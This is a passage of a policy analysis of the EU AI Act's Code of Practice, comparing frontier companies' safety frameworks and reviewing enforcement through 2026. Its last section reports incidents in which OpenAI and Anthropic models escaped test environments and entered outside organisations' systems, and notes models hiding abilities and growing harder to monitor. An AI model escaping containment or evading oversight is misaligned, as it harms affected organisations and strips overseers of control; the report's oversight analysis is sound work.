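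If a model qualifies for the exemption for a given risk, the company doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company doesn't have to make the six-monthly update either. It must justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report.

The exemption should rarely apply to a company's most powerful new model, because that model will normally score higher than its predecessors. A competitor's closed model can't easily serve as the reference either, because the company would need enough information to assess it fully, including its weights. The exemption is better suited to smaller models and modest updates. It could still gradually weaken outside testing, because each update could use the previous one as its reference, and a series of minor improvements could add up to a large one.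 The company is supposed to notice this and stop relying on the exemption.

The final text also keeps the third draft's exemption for a company that can't find a qualified external evaluator. The company must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It judges whether the candidates have enough expertise and adequate security, and how much the lack of an outside test adds to the uncertainty, so two companies whose searches failed in the same way could reach opposite decisions about release.

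The public sees less than the AI Office does, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. They never have to publish one for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". CSET criticises these limits for significantly reducing public scrutiny. The limits also make it harder for outsiders to test the claim that companies share a common template, because a company could give the AI Office a detailed framework and publish only a thin summary.

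### "Best practice" and "state of the art"

The chapter's main safeguard against giving companies too much freedom is in its glossary. "Best practice" means the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best at a given time. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". METR therefore reads Commitment 1 as requiring companies to meet and exceed best practice.

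This higher standard applies to the framework, model evaluations, and the methods for modelling and estimating risks. Safeguards and safety margins need only be "appropriate", and the glossary lets a company meet that requirement through best practice. But under one recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

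In principle, these definitions could raise standards over time. If one company develops a better way to detect a model that is hiding its abilities, and other companies accept the method, it becomes best practice and a state-of-the-art evaluation must go beyond it. Companies have to keep their frameworks at least state of the art. They must also update a Model Report if better evaluation methods seriously undermine their reasons for accepting a risk. A fixed list of tests from July 2025 would have become outdated. The forefront of research also includes work by universities and government institutes, so companies can't claim that only their own methods count.

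How much the Code changes also depends on what companies were already doing. CSET judged in July 2025 that the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices", and noted that almost no companies had defined acceptable levels of risk. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done voluntarily. A comparison like this could help a regulator determine what best practice is.

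One objection to the definitions is that the few regulated companies decide what best practice is. If they all find a precaution too expensive, none has much reason to accept it as best practice, and going a little beyond a low standard is easy. Best practice is also defined by what companies accept "at any given point in time", so the standard could fall if they abandoned a practice together. The chapter doesn't specify how many companies must accept a method or who settles a disagreement.

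In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) makes the related objection that companies justify criteria they have set themselves, and that some of their choices look technical but are value judgements. For example, when OpenAI tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task but declined. This is cautious, because a company that counted refusals as failures would report lower capabilities for the same model and might place it in a lower risk tier.

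The objection is stronger for thresholds than for test methods. Researchers can show that one test detects more of a model's abilities than another, but better science alone can't determine how much risk society should accept. Without a public threshold, even METR, an outside organisation, used companies' judgements as a reference point for its biological tier. The tier relies partly on three companies' precautionary decisions that their own models might have reached a similar level, and METR presumes that any model with similar test scores has reached it too.

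Under Measure 10.1, the AI Office can ask a company to justify its choice of a best practice or a state-of-the-art method, and it can compare the answers across companies. Martino Lena would also have the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where companies face such choices. Companies would have to explain their decision at each point, but could still reach different decisions.

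## Whether companies have converged on the template

The chapter does not require companies to choose the same threshold, so if their frameworks are becoming more alike, something other than the text must be the cause. People who expect convergence cite the importance of the EU market and the cost of satisfying several regulators separately.

### The argument for convergence

In *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Siméon Campos, founder of the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, complained that companies had been "cherry picking" their safety practices. One covered persuasion, another covered cyberattacks, and none led on everything. He expected the Code's four compulsory risks to change this. He also thought the demand for "state-of-the-art" methods would keep companies improving, because the AI Office could ask them to adopt a good new method within eight to twelve months. Company representatives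 had told him that the Code was a much higher priority for them than voluntary promises such as those made in Seoul.

Henry Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that companies following the Code gain a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. This overstates the legal effect, but the Commission's promise of simpler supervision is still a good reason to sign. Papadatos added that global companies might find it easier to apply the Code everywhere than to run separate processes for different markets.

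Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, argues that EU requirements will spread if meeting them costs less than maintaining a separate set of documents for every regulator. In February 2026 he saw several obstacles, including a shortage of qualified outside evaluators and the lack of agreed evaluation methods. He warned that a company could end up preparing five different packages if the AI Office accepted reports in any format, and he wanted the Office to publish a common format before enforcement began in August. In October, GovAI was still recommending a standard format for results on biological risks. Christoph also expected some countries that want to build their own AI to prefer their own rules, even at a higher cost.

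Two of these three advocates have ties to the Code and to each other. SaferAI advises companies as well as governments, and helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Campos also co-wrote Stelling and colleagues' comparison of company practice with the Code. Papadatos gave feedback during the Code's drafting and thanks Campos for comments on his article. They know the subject well, but they have a stake in the Code's success.

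Campos was more hopeful about the Code improving the best practice than the worst, because he expected the weakest companies to "play hardball" and do as little as they could. He did not predict that all companies would converge, and if he is right, the Code could improve safety while the gap between them stays wide.

### Who signed and who refused

*EU's new AI code of practice could set regulatory standard* (Gross, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories by early August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the chapter relevant to a common safety framework. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that slowing approvals or exposing trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

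Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The second objection is hard to reconcile with the chairs' mandate, which let them specify the Act's duties but not add to them, and with the Commission's finding that the Code was adequate. Kaplan was referring to the whole Code, including the copyright chapter, so his statement doesn't show which safety measures Meta objected to.

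Refusing to sign doesn't release Meta from Article 55, which binds every provider of a model with systemic risk on the EU market. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, the AI Office's first information requests assume that a company has either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters some other way. If so, a company that refuses to sign still has to answer questions based on the Code.

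Outsiders have also started using the Code to assess companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the practices of eight companies with the chapter's measures. It lists a framework for five of them, including Meta and xAI, and none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Any convergence so far is therefore mostly among American companies.

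### Three frameworks compared

Papadatos wrote in July 2025 that no company's framework comprehensively addressed all four of the chapter's compulsory risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now name all four in some form. The table compares the three companies on five of the chapter's requirements, using OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and Anthropic's account of its policies on its Transparency Hub. The information on Google's governance section comes from a GovAI staff member's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

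| | Anthropic (Transparency Hub summary) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, manipulation | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, manipulation | Cyber, CBRN, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| Tiers | A tiered system for these risks | Three tiers each for cyber, CBRN and loss of control; none for manipulation | "Critical" levels for severe harm; lower "tracked" levels for CBRN and for misalignment |
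| Timeline to the next tier | None in the summary | None | Early-warning thresholds instead of dates |
| Responsibility | Board and an independent trust receive risk reports under the voluntary policy | The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk for EU purposes | Assigned within the company, but without naming who decides |
| Updates | No schedule in the summary | Assessment at least every 12 months; legal team oversees changes | Periodic review |

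OpenAI's document is the clearest sign of the Code's influence, because it repeats details that a company is unlikely to have come up with on its own. OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. It plans lighter tests at "trigger points" between full assessments. Every six months it will consider whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models, subject to the chapter's exceptions for an unchanged model, an imminent successor, or a model that is "similarly safe or safer".

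Google DeepMind's security recommendations have moved closer to the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Earlier versions of its framework recommended RAND's second security level for dangerous capabilities that people might misuse. The April 2026 version adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, the same two groups that every signatory's Security Goal must cover. Google introduced the stricter level nine months after the Code came out, so the Code may have influenced the change, though Google could also have been responding to growing concern about insiders.

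The companies have followed the chapter less closely where its requirements are difficult to meet. Measure 1.1 requires an estimate of when a company's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, and OpenAI's public document omits it. That document only summarizes the framework OpenAI must give the AI Office, so the estimate may exist but not be public. Google's early-warning thresholds are useful for flagging that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, but a regulator can't use them to estimate when that will happen.

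Manipulation is a clearer gap. The chapter requires tiers for all four risks, but OpenAI publishes none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true of election interference, for example, where the harm depends on how people use a model at scale. But the chapter makes no exception for manipulation, and OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks.

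Even when companies use the same risk label, they can define it differently. OpenAI has tiers for "CBRN", but the tier for helping novices covers only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI argues that it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Google's tracked and critical CBRN levels differ only in whether the likely harm is "significant" or "severe", and the GovAI reviewer found no explanation of how the company distinguishes the two.

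Neither company's public wording reflects the external evaluation duty that remained in the final Code. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. Google says it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate". Both companies could still be meeting the chapter's requirement, but a reader couldn't tell from these documents.

Google is also more willing to release a model if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, reasoning that its own model would probably add little risk. This reasoning is close to the marginal-risk clauses that the AI Office wants companies to use only in exceptional circumstances, yet Google lists it among the ordinary considerations.

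### California's law as a second template

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary policy, and its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework and uses its Frontier Governance Framework as both its Californian framework and the public summary of its European one. Google DeepMind still has a single framework. The GovAI reviewer welcomed this and thought the other companies did not need separate documents.

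OpenAI's combined document supports Christoph's argument, because one text serves two regulators. The split between legal and voluntary documents is evidence against it. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks, and applies only the relevant parts of that framework in the combined document. Anthropic's voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but manipulation appears only in its compliance framework. Two companies can therefore produce similar compliance documents while keeping different policies for the risks they consider most important.

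OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, describes the company's alignment with the Code mainly as a continuation of earlier work. It mentions testing before release, published system cards, outside testers and the Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023. OpenAI has an interest in presenting itself as an early adopter, but most of these practices do predate the Code. The main safety addition is the Frontier Governance Framework.

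California's SB 53 also makes it harder to credit the Code with the new documents. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic published its compliance framework less than two weeks earlier to meet that deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described the framework as the first such plan from a major AI company. The framework also covers manipulation, which is better evidence of European influence because manipulation is on the Code's list of risks but outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

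California's SB 53 and the Code overlap, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework, while the Code requires at most a public summary. The California law may therefore make it easier for outsiders to compare companies. Definitions of risk also differ. OpenAI's includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, figures taken from SB 53, but the AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no threshold for deaths or damage.

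OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines wording from the Code and from California's law. It follows the Code's description of people being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, and adds California's wording on conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The six-monthly review of Model Reports, by contrast, applies only to models covered by the EU AI Act.

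### SaferAI's scores

In a study published in December 2025, SaferAI scored twelve company safety frameworks on 65 criteria based on how other high-risk industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52%.

The last figure is the most relevant to convergence. If all twelve companies had the same practices, this imaginary company would score no higher than any real one. It scored 17 percentage points higher than the best of them, so companies still had different strengths five months after the Code's publication. This fits Campos's complaint about cherry picking, although the figure comes from his own organisation, which had also helped write one company's framework.

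The low scores don't show that companies were breaking the Code, because SaferAI measured their published promises against practice in other industries, which often require more than the Code does. Because the study measured promises, a company could also score well while ignoring its own framework. The study came out before OpenAI's new document and Google's latest version. Scoring the 2026 documents the same way would show whether the gap between the highest-scoring company and the imaginary company has narrowed.

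### Who defines the key terms

Martino Lena's objection that companies justify criteria they have set themselves also applies to these newer frameworks. OpenAI decides what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice, and Google decides when harm becomes "severe". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders that makes a similar complaint about evidence. The Future Society and other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about computing power and test results.

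Papadatos accepts that companies keep this discretion, but argues that regulators don't yet know enough to set good thresholds for every risk and that companies must at least choose theirs in advance. He wants later rules to go further, as in American aviation, where the regulator accepts no more than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. AI is still far from such a standard because it lacks the long accident records that make it possible to estimate this rate in aviation.

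Campos offers a different defence, arguing that a company can't satisfy the Code by exploiting the wording of a single measure, because each measure serves a broader commitment to keep risks acceptable. This should help against a company that deliberately runs the required tests badly, but it helps less against one that sets a high threshold, because the company also decides what "acceptable" means.

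The AI Office can settle some of these terms. It held a workshop on what makes an external evaluator qualified and independent, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (European Commission). Clear criteria would make it harder for a company to claim that it couldn't find a suitable evaluator, but they wouldn't determine how much risk the company should accept after the evaluation.

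### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, who had found the Office's supervision very cooperative until then. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

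Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that one security question was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. The requests concern companies' conduct, including external evaluation, the subject on which the public frameworks are vaguest.

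The question about containment arose from incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, in which their models had left test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, which became public in October. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked for more detail on the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

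The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

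Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Papadatos wrote in 2025 that models used only for a company's internal research fall outside the Act and therefore outside the Code. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The research exemption covers work before a model reaches the market, so the answer may also depend on whether the models involved were already on sale.

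Whether the research exemption covers tests like these will affect how much of the chapter the AI Office can enforce. Signatories have agreed to hold back development, as well as release, when a risk is unacceptable. If the exemption applies, that commitment would be hardest to enforce while a company is still finding out what its model can do.
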